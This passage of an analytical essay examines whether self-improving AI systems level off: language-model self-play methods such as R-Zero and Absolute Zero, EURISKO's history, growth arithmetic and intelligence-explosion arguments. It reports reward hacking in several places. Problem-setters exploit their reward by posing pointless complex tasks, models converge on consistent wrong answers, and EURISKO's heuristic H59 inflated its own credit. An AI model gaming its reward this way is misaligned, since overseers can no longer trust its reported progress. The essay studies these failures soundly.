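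Falling accuracy doesn't fully explain the timing of the decline. The 4-billion-parameter model still improved slightly in the third round, when more than a third of the answers were wrong.

### Checked answers against voted answers

Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero with Absolute Zero, and R-Zero scored higher in mathematics with all four base models they tried. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, R-Zero scored 53.72 and Absolute Zero 52.68. But R-Zero was trained on mathematics questions and Absolute Zero on code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checker. It also stopped after three rounds, before the fourth-round drop in the table. It shows that voted answers can work well for a short time, but it doesn't show which method would keep working longer.

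Experiments on problems that the model didn't write better isolate the effect of the answers. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 as it trained on its own majority votes. The average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model was answering "1" to nearly every question. Its attempts all agreed, so the reward was close to its maximum, but 1 was the correct answer to only about 2.4% of the questions. No Challenger was involved, so bad questions can't have been the cause.

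*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop, in which a popular wrong answer wins the vote, training makes it more popular, and it wins the next vote more easily. The majority answer was also wrong much more often on harder questions. The proposed remedy gives more weight to answers that an external tool has verified.

*JURY-RL* (2026) uses votes only to nominate an answer, and a proof check decides whether to reward it. When the check couldn't confirm the answer, rewarding the majority answer anyway gave worse results than using majority votes throughout. Giving no reward was safer but slowed learning. A more elaborate fallback rule scored 1.3 points higher on average than giving no reward, and came within 0.1 points of training on the true answers. A checker therefore helps only if the system also handles the cases the checker can't decide.

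Besides an outside checker, another protection against this collapse is to stop the reward from acting directly on the words of the final answer, so that it shapes only the reasoning before them. *Don't Peek at the Answer* also tested this method, and accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained with the correct answers. This result doesn't show whether the method would also work for long on questions that the model writes itself.

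*Survive or Collapse* (2026) comes closest to the relevant comparison because its models write their own tasks. It separates the gate that filters which tasks enter the training set from the reward that scores the model's answers. With a strict gate, training remained stable under every reward tested, even one based only on the model's agreement with itself. None of the rewards prevented collapse when the gate was removed.

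If this result holds more widely, a self-improving system may be able to mark its own answers without an external check, provided that something reliable controls which problems it trains on. Absolute Zero's filter is strict, admitting a task only if Python can run it and get the same output twice. R-Zero's filter relies on the Solver's own votes. This helps, since removing the filter cut the average on general reasoning benchmarks from 31.15 to 26.69, but it can't exclude a question on which seven of the ten answers give the same wrong answer.

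In the same experiments, training surprisingly collapsed faster when the task-setter had access to true answers but the solver was rewarded only for consistency than when neither had access. Better tasks helped the solver reach consistent but false answers sooner. When the gate gradually became less strict, the measures inside the training process became abnormal well before accuracy on separate test questions fell, so someone who watched only the test scores would notice the problem late.

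### Correct answers to useless questions

A sound checker ensures that accepted answers are correct, but not that the problems are worth solving. Most of these systems reward the problem-setter according to how often the solver succeeds. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) attributes the plateau in long runs to this reward, which the problem-setter learns to exploit by posing artificially complex problems that teach the solver little.

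Absolute Zero's formula could reward pointless problems. A program that performs thirty useless steps of arithmetic could earn its proposer 0.9 if the model gets the output wrong nine times out of ten. Python would still confirm the output correctly each time. H59 exploited the same kind of fault in EURISKO, but here it affects the choice of problems.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* measures progress by counting how many problems the system eventually solves from a hard set chosen in advance. The system can write its own practice problems, but someone outside the loop chooses the problems it is practicing for, so it can't improve its result by making the test easier.

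It is also hard for a system to measure how varied its own problems are. Without R-Zero's penalty for repetition, the 4-billion-parameter model's score in mathematics fell from 49.07 to 45.76. But the penalty compares only the wording of questions, and only within one batch. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls the result a "Diversity Illusion". A question about trains and a question about water tanks can look different but require the same reasoning, and a system that compares questions only within a batch can return to the same types several rounds later. EURISKO similarly produced new concepts that turned out to be old ones.

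A language model in one of these loops can always write another question, so its task list never looks empty and the loop doesn't stop the way EURISKO's Traveller agenda did. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), once a model has learned what it can from its material, further training behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own outputs. The weights keep changing, but the model learns nothing new. Exhaustion is therefore harder to notice than it was in 1983, when Lenat could watch the agenda get shorter.

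*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, treats collapse as the default outcome of self-play when the gate or the reward no longer reflects reality. It also reports that long conversations between copies of a language model drift toward the same few states whatever topic they start from. A loop whose only input is its own output seems to lose variety unless something counteracts this.

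### Bringing new material into the loop

Some proposed remedies add outside information but still have the model write the questions. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one model writes questions and another answers them using a search tool, which the system relies on to improve. This suits factual questions, which models are poor at checking for themselves. But what the system can learn depends on what other people have written and keep adding.

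*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) modifies R-Zero by showing the Challenger a few human-written examples so that it makes new tasks like them. The Solver then trains on questions of medium difficulty from both the human and the synthetic sets. *J-Zero* (2026) instead trains a judge along with the challenger and the solver. This brings the evaluator inside the loop too, where its errors can grow as training continues.

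Huang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on mathematics problems labelled with human answers, which raised its score from 42.58 to 48.99, almost exactly what three rounds of R-Zero had achieved without labels. Two rounds of R-Zero followed by the labelled problems gave 51.34, so the gains were partly additive. After three rounds, however, the labelled problems brought the score to only 49.62, so they helped less than they had after two. The 8-billion-parameter model still benefited after three rounds, scoring 56.84 with the labelled problems and 53.62 without them.

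## Why EURISKO stopped improving

People who say that EURISKO stopped improving may mean that its Traveller agenda ran out of tasks, that Lenat could no longer get better results from the program, or that he left it for another project. The first event ended only one line of search, and the program went on to other work. Evidence for one of these events is often weak evidence for the others.

### A stalled run, a stuck program and an abandoned project

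The clearest figures for a stalled run come from AM. According to Johnson, the share of AM's attempts that produced a useful concept fell from 62.5% to less than 10% after its first 200 discoveries. AM had begun to define things such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat's totals for EURISKO's work in mathematics don't show whether its last hundred hours produced less than its first hundred.

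A program is stuck in a stronger sense if its author changes it and the results still don't recover. Lenat tried this with AM. He suspected its heuristics suited sets better than arithmetic, so he added some new heuristics, and the hit rate rose slightly. EURISKO's best-documented failures are its attempts to change its own control code. But it won its tournaments without such changes, so those failures can't by themselves explain why it would later stop improving.

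The other evidence that EURISKO was stuck is Lenat's own verdict. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), which Lenat wrote with the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, discusses what "ultimately doomed" both AM and EURISKO. *Lenat's creativity* (1993), a journal discussion of Lenat's programs, also reports his conclusion that the two ultimately fail as creative discovery systems. Lenat knew EURISKO better than anyone, so his loss of confidence is some evidence that it was stuck. But he and Feigenbaum support the verdict with a total running time of several thousand hours, not a record of declining results. That total is also hard to reconcile with Lenat's 1983 figures, which imply about 14,000 hours for fleets and chips alone.

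EURISKO won its second and last national tournament in July 1982, and Lenat changed course within about two years. Lenat (1995) recalls that he and Mary Shepherd began work in 1984 on Cyc, a project to give a computer common-sense knowledge. They thought they had little chance of success but saw no alternative.

### The organisers' threat

The tournament victories may have ended for a reason unrelated to the program's ability. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers were very unhappy after the 1982 win and asked him not to compete again. They said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

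This is a first-hand account, but it comes from only one side and dates from two years after the event. Later versions add no independent support. A reference page about EURISKO on the forum LessWrong repeats the story without a source, and in its version the organisers would have cancelled the competition if Lenat had entered at all. *eurisko lives*, a post on a Traveller forum, leaves open whether they asked him not to return or he "bowed out voluntarily". The timing is also slightly odd, because Lenat's 1983 paper reports the 1982 victory but still announces a plan to enter a fleet in July 1983. The organisers may have made their threat some months after the tournament, or Lenat may have hoped to change their minds.

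Even if Lenat's account is fully accurate, the organisers' threat isn't evidence that EURISKO had plateaued, since they would make it only if they thought the program might win again. Lenat could still run EURISKO on fleets, chips or anything else, but he lost an outside test whose opponents and rules neither he nor the program controlled. Without a third entry, nobody knows whether EURISKO would have adapted to another set of rules, so we can't judge its ability from the lack of further wins.

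Lenat's move to Cyc is harder to treat as an outside event, since he may have moved because he had concluded that EURISKO knew too little.

### From better slots to more knowledge

Lenat's diagnosis changed between 1983 and 1985. The blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023) reprints the abstract, dated January 1983, of Lenat and Brown's paper on why AM and EURISKO appeared to work. Lenat and Brown describe two obstacles to getting knowledge into large AI programs. People lack good tools for entering it, and a suitable representation is difficult to devise as the work proceeds. They considered the second obstacle just as serious as the first, and said they were trying to get EURISKO to extend its own set of slots as it explored new areas. In 1983, Lenat still expected the program to develop the representations it lacked.

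Lenat's other 1983 paper contains a hint of the later diagnosis. EURISKO kept simple models of its users. If someone wrote j for the square root of −1, for instance, the program could guess that the person was an engineer and would be comfortable with long equations. EURISKO learned little about its users, which didn't surprise Lenat, because it had no deep model of the psychology of computer users. He thought such guesses required a massive database about people in general.

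Two years later, Lenat's main explanation had become a lack of knowledge. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) write that machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding had all proved hard to scale up without a substantial base of real-world knowledge, and they cite Lenat's own earlier work among their examples.

By 1987, Lenat had rejected his earlier explanations for why EURISKO stopped improving. He and Feigenbaum had expected the limit to be computing time and had hoped it would be the need for new representations. They decided instead that the machine needed most of "consensus reality", the everyday facts people assume everyone knows, such as that water flows downhill. They thought the programs' few methods had probably been adequate.

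This explanation justified the project Lenat was by then running, which is a reason for caution. But it was also unflattering to him, since it implied that his years of work on heuristics and representation had not been enough. His remark about user models shows that he had begun to think this way before Cyc existed.

### How general knowledge was supposed to help

Lenat and Feigenbaum compare AM and EURISKO to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees to start a large fire. They argue that a program can learn faster the more it knows, partly because it has more to draw analogies from.

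In their plans for Cyc, Lenat and colleagues give the example of a program that contains an analogy between treating an infection and fighting a war, with bacteria matched to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. If the program has a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no medical counterpart, it can propose one and fill in most of the details by substitution. A program with a couple of hundred units will seldom contain anything close enough to adapt in this way. Lenat and Feigenbaum calculate that with a million entries, pairs of entries allow up to a trillion one-step inferences.

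Most of those pairs will be useless, though. The 1985 article gives the example of juries having twelve members and doughnuts selling by the dozen, a match that leads nowhere. Lenat's remedy was to add heuristics for choosing among analogies that favored similarities with a common cause. This brings back the difficulty EURISKO already had, because someone or something has to produce those heuristics and keep them suited to each new area.

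Knowledge should also reduce the number of candidates a program has to test. Lenat and Feigenbaum's best evidence for this comes from Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. For one chemical formula, basic geometry allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form reduced these to 14,715,814. Rules about mass spectrometry and further chemical principles left 1,074,648, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data left one. But Dendral was identifying an existing molecule with chemistry that experts already knew. In a new field, nobody has written such rules for a discovery program to use.

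Lenat and Feigenbaum drew a curve of how fast a program can learn by discovery as its knowledge grows. The curve is almost flat on the left, where they placed AM, EURISKO and every other program written up to then, and rises steeply on the right. They had no measurements for the steep part, and they acknowledged that nobody would know whether the curve kept rising beyond the limits of human knowledge until a program got there.

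Their plan for reaching the steep part required a great deal of external direction at the start. People would first write a broad knowledge base by hand. The program would then add to it by reading, and would rely on its own discoveries only in the last stage. They estimated that the first stage would require under a million frames, which are records like EURISKO's units, and would take about two centuries of one person's labour and $50 million. One estimate behind the million-frame figure assumed that a person forms four new long-term memories an hour over the 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood, or 800,000 in all. The fleet game's units filled about 70 pages, and a million frames of the same length would fill 500,000.

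To test this explanation directly, someone would have to run EURISKO's discovery loop on such a knowledge base and see whether its hit rate held up. Lenat and Feigenbaum made discovery the last stage of a three-decade programme, so Cyc's size or rate of progress wouldn't confirm or refute their explanation of EURISKO until somebody ran a discovery program on top of Cyc.

LessWrong's page makes the more modest claim that EURISKO was limited because people had to enter new concepts and starting heuristics for every subject. This fits the record better. EURISKO designed winning fleets with 146 units about the game and very little everyday knowledge, so it could succeed within a subject without that knowledge. The lack of everyday knowledge could explain why each new subject took so much human work, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the program would stall in a subject that people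 had already described to it.

### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, and Robin Hanson, an economist, debated whether a self-improving program could suddenly become very powerful. Yudkowsky cited EURISKO as a case where this had not happened. He thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, but it "ran out of steam" because its improvements led to too few further improvements. Lenat had helped by pruning its heuristics, and eventually couldn't get it to improve any further.

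Saying that EURISKO produced too few further improvements describes its plateau without explaining it, because the same is true of any loop that levels off. Yudkowsky argued that EURISKO lacked insight, by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. In his view, its changes to itself were either blind, as in evolution, or the product of simple rules. He offered no separate evidence of when EURISKO slowed down or what Lenat tried.

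Hanson objected that Lenat had his own theory of why EURISKO slowed down, and that this theory led him to build Cyc. Hanson found the theory plausible and thought Yudkowsky should at least say why it was wrong. Yudkowsky answered with a list of his earlier essays. Another participant summarised the argument as the claim that nobody can build an AI by entering pieces of knowledge one at a time, because an AI needs to generate that knowledge itself.

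Lenat and Feigenbaum argued in 1987 that strategies for reasoning are themselves pieces of knowledge, and that researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough. If so, people could write down whatever EURISKO lacked. Yudkowsky later agreed that it lacked a kind of knowledge, but he didn't think people could supply it one fact at a time.

The two views imply different kinds of external direction. On Lenat's view, people have to provide a very large stock of starting material, after which the same sort of loop can take over. On Yudkowsky's view, more starting material won't help much unless the system also has a better way of learning. EURISKO's record can't show which view is right because Lenat never ran it with much more knowledge or a much better learning method. Its work on chips slightly supports Lenat's view because heuristics from earlier subjects helped,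 but people had also redesigned the representation for it.

### Explanations without experiments

Soon after Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper appeared, Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained that nobody had rigorously tested Lenat's explanations for AM's success and decline. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, Dietterich (1987) counted three explanations that Lenat had given in turn, based on heuristics, representation and knowledge. He called AM a success because its behaviour was interesting and novel, but a methodological failure because no follow-up studies had established the causes.

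Lenat's addition of new heuristics to AM was a small step towards such a study, but it changed only one factor. The slight improvement doesn't show whether better slots or more knowledge would have helped more. A proper study would run the program with and without each of these three changes, in all eight combinations, and compare the hit rates. The combinations matter because new heuristics might help only once the slots suit them, in which case two of Lenat's explanations would each be partly right.

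Dietterich was testing his hypothesis that AM's operations for creating concepts happened to generate a space dense in interesting mathematics. If so, a brute-force search with the same operations would need only polynomially more tests than AM's guided search, not exponentially more. For example, if the guided search had to test 200 concepts, a brute-force search might need the square of that number, or 40,000 tests, which is feasible, whereas 2²⁰⁰ tests would be infeasible. Dietterich also thought the Lisp representation was unimportant, because AM very rarely used the operations that edited it. This contradicts Lenat's account of AM as a program that worked by editing Lisp.

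Some evidence for the hypothesis came from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University. Shen's program applied a set of operators by brute force and rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and several other operations. It never changed the internal form of the concepts it started from. However, Dietterich's list of its discoveries doesn't include the primes, and Shen developed the operators after AM's discoveries were known.

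The hypothesis also explains AM's success better than it explains why AM stopped. One natural extension is that AM stopped because it reached the edge of the dense region. A program there would need new operations suited to what lay beyond, and the histories of AM and EURISKO don't show that it could reliably find them on its own.

More than twenty years later, *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a forum post, reported that nobody, as far as its writer knew, had independently confirmed EURISKO's results or seriously tried to. It asks whether the program might have been a case of Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people. The comparison can't explain everything, since the fleets beat real opponents and Gibbons built one of the chip designs. But Lenat's choices during his morning reviews may have largely determined the program's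 direction. If so, EURISKO would have stopped improving when he turned to something else, and neither its slots nor its lack of common sense would be needed to explain why.

### The recovered program

Lenat died in August 2023. In recent decades, he had told people who asked that he had kept no copy of AM or EURISKO. White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* how the code was found that November. Lenat's thesis named AM's files, and a search for those names led to an online archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory computers. Lenat's area of the archive also held EURISKO and files related to Traveller. A password had protected all of it until his death.

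A programmer known as seveno4 then ran EURISKO, reportedly with almost no changes, on Medley Interlisp, a free system descended from the one on Lenat's Xerox workstations. *What people are saying*, a page from the Interlisp project, mentions a video of the program running. Anyone can now compile and start EURISKO by following seveno4's instructions, but the instructions include no results, and nobody appears to have published results from a long unattended run.

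Computing time would no longer be much of an obstacle. If a modern computer ran EURISKO 1,000 times faster than Lenat's workstation did, the 1,300 hours of fleet work would take about 80 minutes. A week of computing would equal 168,000 hours on his workstation, far more than Lenat ever gave the program. That should be enough for long runs without human review, which could show whether Lenat's corrections prevented a decline or only saved time.

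The program's Worth scores couldn't be used to measure success, given what H59 did to them. Instead, people could judge random samples of new concepts without knowing whether they came from early or late in the run. For fleets, a separate simulator could match each new design against the 1981 winner. Repeating the run with slot creation switched off, with extra knowledge or with daily pruning would be a start on the follow-up studies Dietterich wanted. Logging AM's operations could also show how often it actually edited Lisp.

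The main difficulty is that the recovered version may not be the one that won. It comes from the laboratory's archive, while Lenat did the fleet work on Xerox machines whose later files may be lost. Speculation on LessWrong that he kept a version for use with Cyc conflicts with his statement that he had no copy.

The Traveller files could provide some clues. The 1983 paper shows that the EnergyGun unit was created at 16:19 on 4 June 1981. If a recovered unit has the same creation time and the reduced Worth of 100, it must have been saved after many of the simulated battles. If its Worth is still 500, or the unit is missing, the files probably date from before most of that work. *eurisko lives* reports that the people working on the recovery have promised to release the Traveller material.

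Because of this uncertainty, a good result would be more informative than a bad one. If even an early version kept producing useful heuristics for thousands of hours without human correction, the claim that EURISKO inevitably stopped improving would be wrong. If the run stalled, the cause might be a flaw in the design, but it might equally be a missing file, a bug that Lenat later fixed, or a heuristic that he would have deleted.

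## When improvements compound and when they level off

The gain per cycle, k, is the further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO's k was below 1. Nobody has measured it, but simple arithmetic shows what would follow if he was right.

### Adding up the gains

Suppose someone improves a system by one unit. The improved system then finds k more units, which lead to k² more, and so on. The total is

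T = 1 + k + k² + k³ + ...

Multiplying every term by k gives

kT = k + k² + k³ + ...

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves T(1 − k) = 1, so

T = 1/(1 − k)

This holds only if k is below 1. Otherwise the terms don't shrink, and the total grows without limit.

| k | Total after 10 cycles | Total after 50 cycles | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 9.95 | 10 |
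| 1 | 11 | 51 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | 1,281 | no limit |

The difference between 0.9 and 1.1 is enormous in the long run but hard to see early on. After three cycles the totals are 3.4 and 4.6, and noisy measurements could easily hide that gap.

Yudkowsky's example was an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Someone could run the compiler on its own code to make it faster. If it always finishes its search for speedups, a second pass gains nothing, because the faster compiler finds the same speedups sooner. But a compiler that normally runs out of time could use the extra speed to search further.

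Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and the speedup it finds is proportional to how much it searches. The new version can search 20% more in the same time, so it produces a compiler 20% × 1.2 = 24% faster than the original. The next pass gives 20% × 1.24 = 24.8%. The successive gains are 20, 4 and 0.8 percentage points. Each is 0.2 times the one before, so k is 0.2 and the total speedup cannexceed 20/(1 − 0.2) = 25%. Yudkowsky called the assumption of proportional speedups unrealistic. A real compiler would probably find the largest speedups first and level off sooner.

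A loop with k below 1 can still be very useful if improvements keep arriving from outside. If people contribute one unit every cycle, progress settles at 1/(1 − k) units per cycle. At k = 0.9, the system improves ten times as fast as it would from their work alone, and 90% of the progress comes from the loop. All of that progress still depends on people, because once they stop contributing, each cycle's gain is 10% smaller than the last and shrinks toward zero.

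Outside help does more when it raises k itself. Raising k from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the eventual total from each later one-unit improvement, from 5 units to 10. Lenat may have raised k when he divided heuristics into slots, since this made later changes more likely to work. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later identified the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue in whether machine intelligence could grow explosively.

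Even when k is above 1, growth may be too slow for people to notice an explosion. The blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially but doesn't make its owner suddenly rich. At k = 1.1, the gain per cycle doubles about every seven cycles, which could take seven weeks or seventy years depending on how long a cycle takes.

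### When k changes

The formula assumes that k stays constant, which is unlikely. Suppose k starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.05 each cycle as the system uses up the easy improvements. The gains rise at first, from 1 to 1.1 to 1.155, and an observer might reasonably conclude that they would keep growing. They then shrink, and the total levels off at about 9.4 units. A steady k of 0.9 produces a larger total, even though its gains shrink from the start.

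Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call such episodes growth spurts and describe two ways they could end in AI research. First, AI may improve only some parts of a process. If training a model has two steps that each use 50 units of computing, cutting one step to a tenth reduces the total from 100 to 55. Cutting the same step to a tenth again saves only another 4.5 units, and the total can't fall below 50 unless the other step improves. Second, some parts have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed.

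But k can also rise. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A model that can't write working code doesn't help an AI researcher, however much it improves on its predecessor.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds rising difficulty into the calculation. His version of k is

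R = χa/σ

Here, a measures how strongly an increase in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify one another when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

In one version of the model, capability x runs from 0 to a limit of 1, and σ = 2/(1 − x), so difficulty rises steeply near the limit. If χa stays at 4, an invented value, then R = 2(1 − x). R starts at 2, reaches 1 when capability is halfway to the limit, and keeps falling. The loop amplifies itself at first and then stops, although AI is helping as much as ever. Burtsev allows that a major scientific advance could move the limit. The loop might produce that advance itself, or people might have to.

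More computing or more researchers can speed up progress in this model without changing R, so the speed of progress is poor evidence of whether R is above 1. When R is above 1, the time needed to build a new system also limits how fast gains can multiply. If R is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, a small lead takes at least about ten months to double, however much the lab spends.

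Shrinking gains don't always imply a ceiling, however. If a system's successive gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any number, but it grows very slowly and is only about 14 after a million cycles. Such a system would improve without bound and never take off, so ruling out a takeoff doesn't prove that self-improvement has a limit.

### The bootstrap fallacy

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) considers whether a machine could improve itself without limit. AI researchers had called the belief that it could the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall uses "universality" for the level of ability, if such a level exists, at which a program could do this. He reviews the arguments on both sides and concludes that universality is possible.

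The main evidence against unlimited self-improvement in AI was fifty years of failure. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which helped found AI as a field, listed self-improvement as a problem to study. According to Hall, the programs that followed either learned only within a predefined area or were general but "learned" only when people programmed them. He finds it ironic that critics most often cite AM and EURISKO, since these came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted. He adds that no animal has improved itself without limit either, since chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI and individual humans don't experience runaway growth in intelligence.

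This record shows that particular systems had limits. As Hall recognises, saying that every possible system has limits is a much larger claim. Part of the record is also out of date. Hall wrote that automatic programming had largely disappeared and expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but writing code has since become one of the things language models do best.

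The argument from inductive bias is more general. To get from examples to a rule, a learner needs some prior preference among rules, called its inductive bias. After 2, 4, 8, for example, the next number could be 16 if each number doubles, or 14 if the gaps are 2, 4 and 6. A stronger bias allows faster learning but over a narrower range, so on this argument any learner efficient enough to use must also be limited.

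The premise is sound, but the conclusion depends on how varied the world is. François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a related argument from the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers that the real world is far more orderly than that average. Human brains work on the Moon, although they did not evolve there, because the Moon has enough in common with Earth. A bias towards regularities that hold everywhere does a learner very little harm.

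Hall adds that a learner can acquire some of its biases from experience, and that a community can try out many biases even if each member's stay fixed. The remaining argument is that a learner has to begin with some bias it didn't learn. That initial bias is a form of external direction, but someone may have to supply it only once.

On the other side, Hall cites Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction. Given a sequence of symbols, it considers every program that could have produced the sequence and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. The method will eventually find any pattern that a program can generate. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to ever better approximations. He takes this to rule out a proof that learning must stop at a fixed level.

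He calls this result only suggestive, and it is weak evidence here. It doesn't establish how long each better approximation would take, and a system that needs a billion years of computing for its next improvement has in practice stopped improving. Solomonoff induction also describes how a perfect learner would predict a sequence supplied from outside, so it can't show that a learner could do without outside data.

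Evolution is stronger evidence because it has happened. Each new structure increases the number of possible further changes. The same growth stalled AM, and Hall reasons that it should have stalled evolution at single-celled life. Since it didn't, something must keep the search manageable as complexity grows. Hall quotes John McCarthy, who was puzzled that small genetic changes can produce so many interesting differences between animals. Lenat wanted the same property from his slots.

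Evolution produced open-ended improvement without anyone pruning its results, so such improvement doesn't require an intelligent supervisor. But the environment tested every organism and posed new problems as it changed, and it was never part of the loop in the way that EURISKO's heuristics were. Evolution also ran for billions of years across an enormous number of organisms.

Hall finds the scientific community the most compelling example. Individual scientists age, forget and get stuck in their assumptions, but the community has repeatedly replaced its basic ideas, and he sees no upper bound on what it can learn. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines. Hall infers that unlimited feedback would need many AIs as capable as research scientists, so any takeoff would come more slowly than some people feared.

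His premise that science has no visible ceiling seems right. He also says that science and technology have improved themselves along an exponential trend, but this supports his argument less than it appears to. Cunningham and colleagues point to research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more research effort. A loop with k below 1 and a growing supply of researchers could produce the same exponential curve. Science also relies on experiments, whose results come from nature rather than from other scientists. Its history is good evidence that a community can keep learning if it has new people and can test its ideas against the world, but it doesn't show what a fixed community could do without new observations.

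### Rewriting only what it can prove

Evolution and science both make many bad changes and discard them later. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would make a change only after proving it worthwhile. He named it the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel.

The machine runs a program that acts in the world alongside one that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code and what its designers know about its environment, and with a utility function that defines what counts as doing well. The proof search looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than continuing with the old code. If it finds both, the machine switches. Because the old code would have kept searching for other rewrites, the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for a different one. In principle,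 the machine can rewrite any of its code this way, including the proof search.

This would have stopped EURISKO's self-deleting heuristic if the axioms described the consequences correctly, but not necessarily H59. If the utility function had counted the discoveries credited to each heuristic, the machine could have proved that adding a name to the list was an improvement. A proof can show that a rewrite serves the utility function, but not that the designers chose the right one. The axioms also come from outside, and if they misdescribe the world, a valid proof can justify a harmful change. The machine may later revise the axioms, but only after a proof from the original ones.

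Gödel's incompleteness theorems also limit the machine. If a set of axioms is consistent, covers ordinary arithmetic, and has theorems that a program can list, then some true statements can't be proved from it. The machine may therefore have to ignore helpful rewrites because it can't prove that they help. It also can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, so its designers have to assume they are.

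The computation needed to find proofs is probably a bigger obstacle in practice. A simple search through all strings of 50 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 20, would have to cover about 10⁶⁵ candidates, and a proof about a real program would be far longer. A cleverer search could do better, but this method suits useful heuristics especially poorly because they come without guarantees. The axioms could include probabilities, which would let the machine prove that a gamble was worth taking, but someone would need to supply those probabilities or a way to learn them. The Gödel machine's guarantee covers the quality of each rewrite, not the number it finds, so its k is zero if it never finds a proof.

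### What a closed program can produce

Another argument is that no program, whatever its design, can produce more information than people put into it, so a loop with no outside input can't make itself more capable.

One version of this is a mathematical fact. The information in a piece of data can be defined as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it. Suppose a program runs for t steps with no input and no randomness. The program and the number t completely determine the result, so the result contains at most the information in the program plus roughly log₂ t bits and a small overhead. For 10¹⁸ steps, log₂ t is only about 60 bits.

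But this measure ignores the work needed to get an answer. A very short program could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to its end and working backwards. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them every second would need 10¹⁰² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The perfect strategy contains almost no information beyond the rules, but nobody can use it. A program that finds a strong move in one second has something valuable that the rules alone didn't provide.

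DeepMind's program AlphaZero shows that a machine can learn to play chess well by playing against itself, starting with the rules and no human games. A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win, and a search used this information to look ahead. The search usually chose better moves than the network alone, so the network trained on those moves and on the results of the games. This improved the network, which in turn improved the next search. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training.

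The random choices in AlphaZero's games added information in the technical sense, but no knowledge of chess. AlphaZero is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a system needs new facts from outside to become more capable. It is much weaker evidence that a system can do without external direction. The rules of chess determine who has won, so AlphaZero had a perfect evaluator, and its opponent improved whenever it did, which kept the problems difficult. People designed its learning method and search, and AlphaZero changed neither, so it wasn't self-modifying in the sense that EURISKO was.

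The information argument is much stronger for facts that the system can't derive from what it already has. Self-play can't reveal the date of a battle, for example. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues' models gained little from grading their own answers to trivia questions. Transformer points out that AI can also run through a game's possibilities quickly, potentially billions of times, which it can't do with real-world tasks.

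AI research falls between chess and history. A program can check some improvements, such as faster code, entirely within a computer. Testing whether a new training method works on a large model requires an expensive experiment, and whether the model helps its users depends partly on the users.

### Estimates for AI research

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. They ask when it would cause "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

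- the return to research, which is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort
- the effect of AI capability on research effort
- the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability

Algorithmic efficiency rises when a lab needs less computation to train a model of a given capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability by combining many benchmarks into one score.

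They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. They derive this figure from the relationship between ECI and training compute, assuming that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute. With these values, the loop reaches the threshold if one more ECI point increases research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

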